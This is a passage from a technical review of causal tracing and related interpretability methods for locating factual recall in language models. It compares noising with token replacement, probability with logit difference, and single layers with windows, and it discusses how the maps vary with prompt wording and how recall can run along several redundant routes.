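- Duplicate-token heads respond to the second "John" by attending to the first.
- S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
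- Name-mover heads, active at the final token, copy the name they attend to into the prediction.

Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise to it or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then looked at where the name mover heads attended.

On clean prompts, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Replacing tokens kept this pattern but swapped the two names. Adding noise split the attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

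The split on its own is weak evidence of a broken mechanism. If the giver's name is unreadable, either John or Mary could be receiving the book, so an intact network should also split between them. Zhang and Nanda's next experiment gives stronger evidence. They restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which should be enough to steer the name movers back to "Mary". After token replacement, this worked, and the logit difference returned to 1.04, where 1 is full recovery. After noising, it reached only 0.49, and the name movers' attention didn't return to its normal pattern. Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise also reaches the name movers by other routes, which the restored heads can't correct.

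One duplicate-token head in the first layer helps with the task on clean prompts, but restoring it under noising appeared to hurt performance. With the noise added, the head largely stopped attending to the repeated name, probably because it reads the noised embedding directly.

In a third task, where GPT-2 small has to complete a span of years with a later year, noising produced a messy map. Zhang and Nanda describe the heads found under the two corruptions as mostly disjoint, but in their own lists, each corruption identifies five helpful heads by logit difference, and three of those are shared. The noised results are less consistent between measures, though, as one head helps according to probability but hurts according to logit difference.

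They call all this tentative, and it concerns attention heads in a small model rather than factual recall by MLPs in GPT-2 XL. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) later supported the general worry. It found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution, and constructed examples in which this switches on pathways that the network doesn't otherwise use.

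Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for such pathways in unmodified models. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the larger with 6.9 billion parameters, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons operating outside their normal range. This is reassuring about patching between ordinary sentences, but they did not test interventions that begin with noised embeddings, and their check can miss an abnormal combination of individually normal values. They also planted hidden pathways in the models to test whether distance from normal activations could reveal when an intervention used them. On a pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that had succeeded through the planted pathway. An activation that looks normal where it is inserted may still have abnormal effects later in the model.

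### Hiding the subject with a constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried a third corruption on GPT-2 XL. They point out that a replacement value can delete information about the subject or insert misleading information that disrupts later layers. Noise deletes only part of the information about the subject, because it is added to the original embedding, and it may insert a good deal of misleading information. They instead replaced the subject's embeddings with a constant vector, which contains nothing about the particular subject, and trained that vector to bring the patched run as close as possible to the clean one.

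On held-out prompts, the right answer had a probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% under noise and 8.7% with the constant. The map of attention outputs at the final token was much sharper with the constant than under noise. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas the best window under noise recovered 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% under noise and 1.7% with the constant. Three attention layers each recovered more than 8% when restored alone, so the effect at this site was visible without windows.

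The training favours recovery, which accounts for some of the extra height at the peak. It can't explain why the unimportant layers fell, and that drop suggests noise had spread small, spurious effects over much of the map. These figures are for attention at the late site, so they don't contradict the finding that noising gives the higher MLP peak at the early site. Noise seems to blur the map for late-site attention but sharpen it for early-site MLPs.

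### Probability or logit difference

The measure affects which tokens look important. Zhang and Nanda restored five-layer MLP windows at every token position and summed the effects over all layers. They then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
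| Gaussian noising | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With either corruption, the last subject token stands out far more when effects are measured by probability than by logit difference. With noising and logit difference, the middle tokens even rank above it. The same tendency appears in GPT-J. Compared with noising, token replacement weakens the peak across layers but makes the last subject token stand out more. The claim that effects concentrate at the last subject token therefore survives a change of corruption better than the claim that they concentrate in the middle layers, at least when the measure is probability.

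The measures differ because of how the model turns its raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that most patching effects add up in logits, while probability is exponential in them, so it exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides them elsewhere. If a model choosing between two answers has a corrupted logit difference of −4, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.02. Restoring one state raises the logit difference by 1, which brings the probability to 0.05. Restoring a different state instead raises the difference by 4, which brings the probability to 0.50. The second effect is four times as large in logits but about sixteen times as large in probability, so a site that is moderately stronger than its neighbours can look like the only one that matters.

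Probability can also hide components that make the answer worse. In the indirect-object task, two heads lower the score of the right name. Under token replacement, the right name has an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. Since a probability can't fall below 0, no restored head can have an effect lower than −0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The average was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so the threshold for a harmful head was

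0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027

To be detected, a head has to lower the probability from 0.03 to below 0.003. One of the two harmful heads lowered it by 0.022, almost three quarters of what was left, and was still missed. Logit difference, which has no such floor, detected this head, as did probability under noising, where the corrupted run starts at 0.13 and the probability has further to fall. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with random ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 before any patching. Probability then missed both heads, while logit difference could still detect them.

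The same floor applies to traces of facts. In GPT-J's run on the garbled Space Needle prompt, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.001. A restored state that cut this to 0.0001 would score −0.0009 and look blank on the heat map, even though it would lower the log-odds by a substantial 2.3.

Dividing the change in probability by the corrupted probability exaggerates rises from a low starting point. Zhang and Nanda tried this measure, which comes from earlier work on arithmetic, and found extremely pronounced peaks under token replacement. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 scores 9, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores only 1.

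They recommend logit difference, partly because it cancels out the effect of components that raise both answers' scores equally. But it needs a wrong answer to compare against. Token replacement supplies one ("Kyoto") and noising doesn't, so for noising they used the wrong answer from the replaced prompt. Logit difference also registers changes too small to alter the model's top prediction. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, restored part of one layer's feed-forward output in Qwen3-30B, a model that sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward modules called experts. Restoring one expert's contribution raised the logit difference by 0.463 on average, mostly by raising the right answer's score, but the right answer did not become the top prediction in any of the 128 test cases.

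### One layer or ten

Meng and colleagues restored windows of layers because restoring a single module had almost no effect. Zhang and Nanda confirm this for MLPs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. Their single-layer maps have a weak peak in the middle layers or no peak, whichever corruption and measure they used.

If each layer made its own separate contribution, restoring five layers together should recover about as much as the sum of the five single-layer effects. Zhang and Nanda compared the two. For a window of five centred on layer 4, for example, they restored layers 2 to 6 together, then restored each alone and summed the results. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, as in the 2022 study, the joint peak in the middle layers was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. With other combinations of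 corruption and measure, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed peak.

There are two proposed explanations for the extra recovery from restoring a window of MLPs. When only one MLP is restored, the next still receives noise from the residual stream, so its output remains corrupted and may undo some of the benefit. Restoring a window also overwrites the outputs of the later MLPs in it, which stops them from passing on corrupted information. Alternatively, the layers in the window may do something together that none of them does alone, such as giving the right answer a large boost. In that case the extra recovery reflects a real joint computation, and it would be unfair to call it "inflation".

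Because probability is a nonlinear function of logit difference, restoring several layers together could raise the probability by more than the sum of their separate gains, even if the layers didn't interact. Suppose the corrupted logit difference is −4 and restoring each of three layers adds 2. Restoring one layer raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.12, a gain of 0.10, so the three separate gains sum to 0.30. Restoring all three together raises the logit difference to 2 and the probability to 0.88, a gain of 0.86. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zhang and Nanda also tested windows with logit difference.

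Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect of patching even a single component includes interaction effects, which depend on the states of the other components. They prove that these interaction effects grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, and become negligible when the model behaves almost linearly between the two. Strong noise should therefore make them larger. They also argue that changing the unit of analysis doesn't reliably remove them, so a sum of single-layer effects is a useful comparison for a window but not a measure of its true effect.

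The MLP peak in the 2022 result describes a block of layers, so it doesn't single out the layer that ROME edits. The strongest window, centred on layer 17, runs from layer 13 to layer 22, about a fifth of the network. At the last subject token, the MLP effect was about four times as large as the attention effect. This difference is harder to attribute to windows, because Meng and colleagues used ten layers for both. However, Zhang and Nanda measured how much windows inflate the effect only for MLPs, and the inflation may be different for attention.

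### Noise strength and random seeds

Meng and colleagues varied the noise themselves. When its standard deviation was equal to that of the token embeddings, instead of three times as large, the total effect became so small that they could hardly distinguish the effects of individual states. Uniform noise over a range of three standard deviations either way worked, but produced smaller effects. Noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings was also strong enough for tracing, and corrupting extra tokens after the subject didn't substantially change the results. These checks show that the map doesn't depend on the exact form of the noise. They all used noise, though, so they couldn't have revealed the gap that appeared with token replacement.

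Lu and colleagues repeated the test of noise strength in Qwen3-30B. They kept the layer and expert they had already selected and changed only the scale of the noise. The last column below shows the recovery divided by the drop.

| Noise, in standard deviations | Drop in logit difference | Recovered by one expert | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.098 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.406 | 8% |
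| 3 | 5.70 | 0.459 | 8% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.478 | 8% |

The raw effect grows almost fivefold but the share barely moves, which is good evidence that noise strength mostly sets the scale of this one effect. It is weaker evidence about the map as a whole, because Lu and colleagues didn't search again for the best layer or expert at each noise level, and they patched the final token rather than the subject.

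The results are less stable when researchers repeat the search. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the amplitude of noise on GPT-2 small's embeddings from 0.01 to 5 and selected the connections that seemed to matter at each level. The selected set changed with the amplitude, and its consistency varied most at around 0.2. They used approximate patching scores on standard circuit tasks, so this isn't a test of factual recall. But they also found that exact scores vary a lot between prompts, with the standard deviation of a connection's effect typically about half its mean. When they resampled the prompts, two selected sets shared on average 56% of all the connections that appeared in either, and the sets were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small.

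No published study seems to compare noising with token replacement for factual recall in a newer text model. The original settings are still in use. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) traces 64-layer models using ten draws of noise at three standard deviations, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also corrupts subjects with Gaussian noise.

Two studies of vision-language models compare corruptions, with mixed results. In *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026), adding noise and deleting tokens both produced an early peak, but shuffling the image tokens or blurring the image did not reliably do so. *Where To Look?* (2026) found that the correlation between causal importance and spatial alignment stayed low under two image corruptions. However, two correlations can fairly easily match when both are near zero, and in one model the sign changed.

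Researchers have studied random seeds less than noise strength. Meng and colleagues averaged ten draws of noise per prompt, which should reduce the effect of any unusual draw, whereas Lu and colleagues used one. Lu and colleagues selected the same expert in all 25 combinations of five data splits and five selection thresholds, but they didn't vary the noise across these runs.

A control experiment in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows that a single seed can give an unrepresentative result. The experiment removed randomly chosen attention heads from Pythia 1B. The original seed gave a score of 36.05%, compared with 4.05% with no heads removed, but eight further seeds averaged only 8.02%. In OLMo 1B, the scores for different seeds were within about one percentage point of each other, and the original seed was typical.

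## Does the map change with the wording, the relation or the way the model reaches its answer?

The map changes from prompt to prompt even when the corruption, the measure and the window stay the same. In GPT-2 XL, the early site is clear for facts the model seems to have memorised, but weak or missing when it guesses or follows a cue in the wording. Rephrasing a prompt can also move the peak by several layers. The averaged maps from 2022 can't show these differences because each cell is a mean over about a thousand prompts.

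### What an average can hide

Meng and colleagues averaged raw changes in probability, which gives more weight to facts the model is confident about. In a hypothetical set of ten facts, the noise lowers the right answer's probability by 0.90 for one fact. Restoring the early site recovers 40% of that, or 0.36, and restoring a late site recovers nothing. For each of the other nine facts, the noise lowers the probability by only 0.02. Restoring the early site recovers nothing, and restoring the late site recovers half, or 0.01.

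The average score over all ten facts is 0.036 at the early site and 0.009 at the late site, so the map shows a bright early site that nine of the ten facts lack. Averaging the fraction recovered reverses the order, with 0.04 at the early site and 0.45 at the late site.

An average can also peak at a layer where no single fact does. Suppose half the facts peak at layer 12 and half at layer 20, and recovery for each fact is 0.50 at its peak and falls off in a bell curve with a standard deviation of five layers. The average then peaks at layer 16, where it is 0.36, compared with 0.32 at layers 12 and 20.

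In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives a book. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit, meaning a network of components that together produce the answer, for every prompt. The circuits fell into two clean clusters, depending on whether the giver's name came first or second in the opening pair of names, so an average over all the prompts would blend the two.

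### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where she was born, or it may have inferred the country from her Swedish-sounding name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) built a method, PrISM, to distinguish such cases and then traced each kind separately.

They apply three tests to a prediction. It has to be the right type of thing, such as a place for a birthplace. It has to be among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. And it should not rest on a shortcut. They look for three shortcuts:

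- The answer repeats part of the subject's name.
- The model associates the name alone with that city or country.
- The model gives the same answer when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject.

The number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page is used to estimate whether a model has memorised a fact about that subject. The subjects in the heuristics cases are invented, so the model can't have memorised anything about them.

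| Scenario | How they collected it | Example from GPT-2 XL | What tracing shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact recall | Correct and stable answer, popular subject, no shortcut found | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → Singapore | Clear peak in the middle layers at the last subject token |
| Heuristics | Stable answer, invented subject, one shortcut found | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" → Canada | No decisive position |
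| Guesswork | Obscure subject, answer appears for only one paraphrase | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → Russia (correct: Berlin) | Late layers at the final token |
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentence whose next word is not a name or number | "Walker added an immense amount of material to the" → book | Late layers at the final token, with no critical role for MLPs at the last subject token |

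Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts per scenario in GPT-2 XL and reached the same conclusions in Llama 2 7B and 13B. They used the fractional measure, so confident predictions did not get more weight than others.

The exact-recall result supports the original account. Filtering out guesses and shortcuts leaves a clear early site, as one would expect if that site is involved with memorised facts. Results from a second method are consistent with this. Blocking attention from the final token to the subject lowered the answer's probability by 80% in exact recall, 40% in guesswork and 7% in generic text.

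Saynova and colleagues' test on a mixed sample is evidence against treating the average map as a description of fact completion in general. They pooled 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 heuristics prompts and 330 guesses, and the map again showed a decisive early site, although about 67% of the prompts came from scenarios that don't show one on their own. They don't take this as proof that the 2022 map came from such a mixture.

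They did audit the sample behind that map, which they count as 1,209 prompts. They flagged 510 as possible shortcuts and estimated that about 478 could be exact recall. Some of the 478 may be guesses, because the sample has only one wording per fact. For 22 prompts, garbling the subject made the answer more likely. Eight prompts contain the word "not", so the answer treated as correct makes the statement false. One of them says that a medical association's expertise is not in the field of medicine.

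The four scenarios also differ in how much the answer depends on the subject. If the model answers "Canada" for any name, garbling the name changes the prediction little, so restoring a state at the name can recover little. In generic text, too, the next word often hardly depends on the subject. The early site's absence in these cases is therefore weak evidence that it stores facts, because it would also be absent if it only identified the subject.

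The map also changes with the model's confidence. When Saynova and colleagues traced the least probable predictions instead of the most probable ones, the final token became more important. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL is narrow, since its 1,322 prompts paraphrase only 191 facts.

The scenarios are harder to tell apart from the maps of single prompts than from the averaged maps. A small classifier trained on the tracing effects of individual prompts identified the right scenario 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. In GPT-2 XL, it misclassified 52 of 250 exact-recall prompts as heuristics.

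### The same fact in other words

In July 2026, Benz and colleagues rephrased prompts about two landmarks and traced each version in GPT-2 XL.

| Prompt | Layer found by tracing |
| --- | --- |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
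| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

These are case studies, not a statistical test. Benz and colleagues mention similar patterns for other facts but give no counts, and they write that the variability needs closer study. They also don't report how far the layer with the largest effect moves when only the noise changes. If several layers have nearly the same effect, a small disturbance is enough to change which one ranks first.

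Still, the first and third prompts in the table are worth comparing because both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". Later words can't affect earlier positions, so the clean states at "Tower" are identical at every layer. Anything the MLPs retrieve at that token is retrieved at the same layers in both prompts. If both peaks lie within the name, the move from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from how the model uses those states at later positions, or from the random noise. The peak layer therefore depends on more than where the MLPs retrieve the fact.

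### Neurons that depend on the question

Other studies look for facts in individual MLP neurons, known as knowledge neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether different wordings of a fact lead to the same neurons.

Their methods are variants of integrated gradients, which scores how much the answer depends on a neuron. Let w̄ be the neuron's activation on the prompt, and P(w) the probability of the right answer when the neuron has activation w. The basic score is

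attribution = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Attribution raises the neuron from 0 to its normal activation and adds up the resulting changes in probability. With everything else fixed, the sum is P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability if the neuron were set to 0. Attribution therefore estimates the effect of removing one neuron from an intact run, while causal tracing measures the effect of restoring a whole state or module output in a damaged run. Because removal and restoration can have different effects, the two methods could disagree without either being wrong.

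Chen and colleagues used 27,610 entries covering 36 relations and tested GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each fact, they collected the high-scoring neurons for every paraphrase and computed

consistency = neurons found for more than one paraphrase / neurons found for any paraphrase

They called a fact inconsistent if this fell below 0.1. The share of facts that were inconsistent under all three attribution methods was 42% in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 and 77% in Llama 3.

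The threshold sounds lenient, but the score falls as the number of paraphrases rises. Suppose each of k paraphrases has the same number of neurons, a fraction f of them common to all paraphrases and the rest unique to one. The score is then

f / (f + k(1 − f))

With eight paraphrases, roughly the average in the source dataset, a fact whose paraphrases share half their neurons scores only 0.11. The inconsistent facts averaged about 0.03, which in this simple model means that their paraphrases share about a fifth of their neurons. The results therefore do depend on wording, but less than one might infer from the 0.03 alone.

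Chen and colleagues' erasure experiment doesn't rely on the size of the score in the same way. They zeroed the weights of the neurons found for one wording and checked whether the fact also disappeared under other wordings. In Llama 3, generalisation to other wordings was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones, although erasure worked about equally well for both on the original wording. Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised generalisation for inconsistent facts to 0.40. But the score for leaving unrelated answers alone fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, roughly doubled.

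They conclude that for inconsistent facts, the neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact. This is a problem for anyone who localises a fact from a few prompts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), which links entities in Qwen2.5-7B to single neurons, used two prompts per entity and acknowledges that this can make individual results unstable.

Variation between paraphrases is less of a problem for the claim about middle layers, because two paraphrases can activate different neurons in the same layer. ROME also allows for some variation by averaging a subject's key over several contexts.

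### Corrupting the relation instead of the subject

Standard causal tracing adds noise only to the subject of a prompt. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) added the usual noise to the relation instead, testing GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on 1,207 factual statements.

They again found strong effects in the last layers at the final token, as well as effects in early layers at the relation tokens and in middle attention layers at the last of those tokens. They associate the relation with higher MLP layers and middle-to-upper attention layers, and argue that attention modules encode a significant part of relational knowledge. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) shows traces of individual cases in the same two models. The last relation token was decisive in every case, and the most active MLP layers were either early or middle-to-late.

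Wei and colleagues present this as a departure from earlier work that placed knowledge in lower MLP layers. But when the subject comes before the relation, a relation trace can't detect the early site. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise on the relation doesn't reach the earlier tokens, so the state at "le", the last subject token, is already clean in the corrupted run, and restoring it changes nothing. That part of the map will be blank regardless of where the model stores the fact.

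In such prompts, the last relation token is often also the final token, where tracing the subject had already shown a strong attention effect. The two maps mostly measure different things. One shows what distinguishes the Space Needle from a garbled name, and the other shows what distinguishes "is in the city of" from a garbled relation, so neither maps the whole fact.

Their editing results are harder to dismiss. After ROME edits aimed at relations, GPT-2 XL passed 99.99% of tests of relation knowledge but only 27.92% of tests of entity knowledge. Edits aimed at entities carried over better, scoring 99.93% on entities and 96.12% on relations. On reworded prompts, the scores were 96.6% and 74.46%.

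If a model stored each fact as one unit that could be reached equally well from the entity or the relation, the two kinds of edit should have had similar effects. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model represents entities and relations separately. The asymmetry fits that conclusion, but it could also come from how the edits work. Their tables give no scores for an unedited model, so they don't show how much of the 27.92% is due to editing.

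### Different maps, same mechanism?

When two wordings produce different maps, the model may be computing the answer in two ways, or the search may have picked out different parts of one computation.

There is good evidence that a search can find different circuits even when the model uses the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated circuit search on a task where the model copies a token from earlier in the text. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The 75 circuits they extracted from five Pythia models looked specialised for common or rare tokens, but the connections specific to one group also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on equally common tokens also gave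 different circuits. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks trained to use two separate rules, so they are capable of finding one.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a contrary case. For two prompts testing subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, circuits of 712 and 754 connections had an overlap of only 0.126. One circuit worked fairly well on the other prompt, scoring 0.257 against 0.336 for that prompt's own circuit. In the reverse test, the prompt's own circuit scored 0.072 and the borrowed one scored −0.224, meaning that it favoured the wrong answer. However, the two corruptions changed different nouns in the sentence, which may explain part of the reversal.

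Recalling the current year seems to involve more than one mechanism. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo2-7B for the year in four ways, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", with ten prompts for each. They disabled the MLPs or attention in five adjacent layers, one token at a time. The effects were fairly consistent within each group of ten prompts, but the tokens and layers that mattered changed between groups. By contrast, when the model had to choose a verb tense after a phrase like "In 1960 there", the year tokens mattered most.

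In the smaller OLMo2-1B, ROME edits to "The current year is" changed the stated year to the target in all eight tests, but the model's verb tenses still implied a year between 2020 and 2023. These experiments show that what looks like one fact to a reader can have more than one basis in the model. They are not evidence that the Eiffel Tower prompts use several mechanisms, because they removed components and did not involve a named subject.

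A useful transfer test for the Eiffel Tower prompts would restore the layers around 12 in the prompt that peaks at layer 20, and the layers around 20 in the prompt that peaks at layer 12. If each restoration recovers nearly as much as restoring the prompt's own best layers, the change of peak is weak evidence about the mechanism.

### Is there a stable middle band?

A defender of tracing can concede that the exact layer varies and still argue that a broad middle band is stable. The results of Benz and colleagues lend this some support, since they tended to converge on a similar region. All six peaks in the table lie between layers 12 and 20. The exact-recall averages of Saynova and colleagues also peak in the middle layers in three models.

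But the band is wide, covering 18 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. The original MLP maps used ten-layer windows, so a window centred on layer 12 covers layers 8 to 17, and one centred on layer 20 covers layers 16 to 25. Even so, the band doesn't fit every fact. Benz and colleagues report that a trace for "Elon Musk was born in" would point to layer 7, and peak layers also vary across the 652 facts that Hase and colleagues examined.

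*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) retraced circuits for rating tasks after rewording the instructions. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, circuits from the original and reworded prompts shared 74.9% of their connections, compared with 65–70% for circuits from two halves of the same data and under 5% expected by chance. Rewording therefore changed this circuit no more than switching between halves of the data did.

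To test whether the band is stable for facts, one could choose it using one set of wordings, then measure how much more it recovers on new wordings than other bands of the same width. Nobody seems to have published such a test for causal tracing. Until someone does, a stable middle band is a reasonable hypothesis for facts a model has memorised, but it describes the model's guesses poorly.

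## Is a fact recalled at one site or along several routes?

Even if a stable middle band exists, recall of a fact need not happen entirely there. In the original account, MLPs at the last subject token retrieve the fact, and attention copies it to the end of the prompt. Studies since 2023 support parts of this account, but they also find that the weights of attention heads contain links between subjects and answers, that several components can build up an answer together, and that more than one set of layers can do the same work.

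### Three stages

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced information through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each model. They blocked attention from the final token to chosen earlier tokens, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the answer's probability fell. It fell by 35–45% when they blocked attention to the words outside the subject, and by up to 60%, at higher layers, when they blocked attention to the subject. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final token before information about the subject does.

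To see what the subject's state contains by then, they passed the hidden state at the last subject token through the model's output layer, as though it were the final state, and looked at the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens from GPT-2 XL's state at layer 40 include "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLPs at that token cut this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention there cut it by less than 30%.

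The subject's state thus holds many associations, only one of which answers the prompt. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer's update to the final token ranked the predicted answer first. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention did more than copy whatever ranked highest there.

Geva and colleagues conclude that recall has three stages. Early MLPs add information to the subject's state, the relation passes to the final token, and attention there extracts the attribute that the relation calls for. In this account, the MLPs at the last subject token are still the main source of information about the subject, but the early layers contribute as well as the middle ones. Attention also stores some of the information. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one attention head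 linked a subject token to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were in 150 different heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

The 88% figure is weaker evidence of storage in the early MLPs than it looks. Removing ten of them may prevent the model from identifying what the name refers to, in which case no attributes would appear in the state, wherever they were stored. The test also counts related words, which are not quite the same as facts.

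### Answers that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked more closely at the last stage, mainly in Pythia-2.8B and on a small handwritten set of facts. Because the residual stream is a sum, and the step from the stream to the logits is nearly linear, one can calculate how much each component adds directly to each possible answer. They also split every attention head's contribution according to the token it came from. For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", four mechanisms raise the score of "Italy":

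- Subject heads attend to the Colosseum and promote its attributes, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, without preferring the right one.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLPs at the final token also promote many countries.

Suppose the heads that read the subject add 3 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", while the components that respond to the relation add 2 to the scores of "Italy", "Spain" and "France". "Italy" then scores 5, "Rome" 3, and "Spain" and "France" 2 each. Neither source by itself could have singled out "Italy". The subject heads promote facts about the subject even when those facts don't fit the relation in the prompt. For example, one of them still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

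Chughtai and colleagues compare this with deciding whether a number is divisible by six. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by three, and the network outputs "yes" if the total is above 1.5. The total is 2 for the number 6 but only 1 for 4 or 9, so the network outputs "yes" only for 6. It gets the right answer even though no part of it contains a list of the multiples of six.

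Their account adopts the claim from earlier work that MLPs enrich the subject, without testing it. The link between the Colosseum and Italy may well be in those MLPs. But part of Italy's score comes from components that would add to it for any subject, and tracing the subject can't detect those. The division may also be less sharp in larger models, where preliminary results suggest that the output of relation heads depends more on the subject.

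### Searching for the layers a fact needs

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg asked which layers have to process an entity's name before the model can answer a particular question about it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each, all of which the model answered correctly and all with single-token answers.

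Their method uses two kinds of patching, both applied at the tokens of the name. *Lock* copies the state after one layer into all higher layers, so that no higher layer changes it. *Isolate* sends the name through only a chosen set of layers. Each chosen layer's output goes directly into the next chosen layer, and the layers in between receive states from a prompt about someone else. If another token attends to the name at a skipped layer, it gets information about the wrong person.

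For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the search in one of the models goes as follows:

1. Run the prompt, which gives "German". Run the same prompt about Bill Gates, which gives "English", and save the states at his name.
2. Lock Merkel's state at each layer in turn, starting from the embedding. Layer 9 is the earliest at which the model still answers "German", so the path has to end there or sooner.
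3. Send Merkel's embedding as far up as possible in one jump. A jump into layer 5 fails, because the model answers "English". A jump into layer 4 works, and no longer jump does.
4. Start again from the output of layer 4. The longest jump that works now leads to layer 8.
5. Continue until the path reaches layer 9, or until locking the newest output already gives "German".

This search is greedy because it takes the longest jump available at every step and never goes back to try a shorter one. Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal path, meaning that every layer on it is necessary, but a shorter path may still exist.

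The researchers then repeated the search with the model's last layer as the limit, so it could find paths that finish later. This search found a path different from the primary one for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen.

| Average | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps in the path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
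| Last layer of the path | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Skip size, in layers | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The primary paths are good evidence against recall in a single layer, because most facts needed several layers. The word "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen better than Llama, since 78.6% of primary paths in Qwen skip at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama. Most primary paths in Llama can fairly be described as a contiguous run of early layers, and the average path uses about five of the first five or six.

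An alternative path differs from the primary path but may share layers with it. On the whole, the alternatives use much deeper layers. Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of one path to the end of the other, and at least one combination worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. The layers are therefore interchangeable to some extent.

Models may have spare routes to a fact because other tasks use them. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes earlier work in which models stored facts from fine-tuning redundantly across layers, and the copies supported different multi-step reasoning tasks. It argues that models also store facts from pretraining in this task-specific way. A route that looks spare when the model completes a CounterFact sentence might be the main one for a question in another format.

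### Is the finished state enough?

Hochman and colleagues also tested the state at the end of each path, from which the model should in principle be able to answer. They put that state in some layers and states from the other prompt elsewhere, and the table shows how often the model still answered correctly.

| Intervention at the name | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
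| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the path, then overwrite the finished state | 0.5% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| Put the finished state in the later layers only | 55.5% | 23.4% | 44.0% | 23.2% |
| Put it in the path's layers and the later layers | 65.6% | 51.8% | 46.8% | 35.5% |
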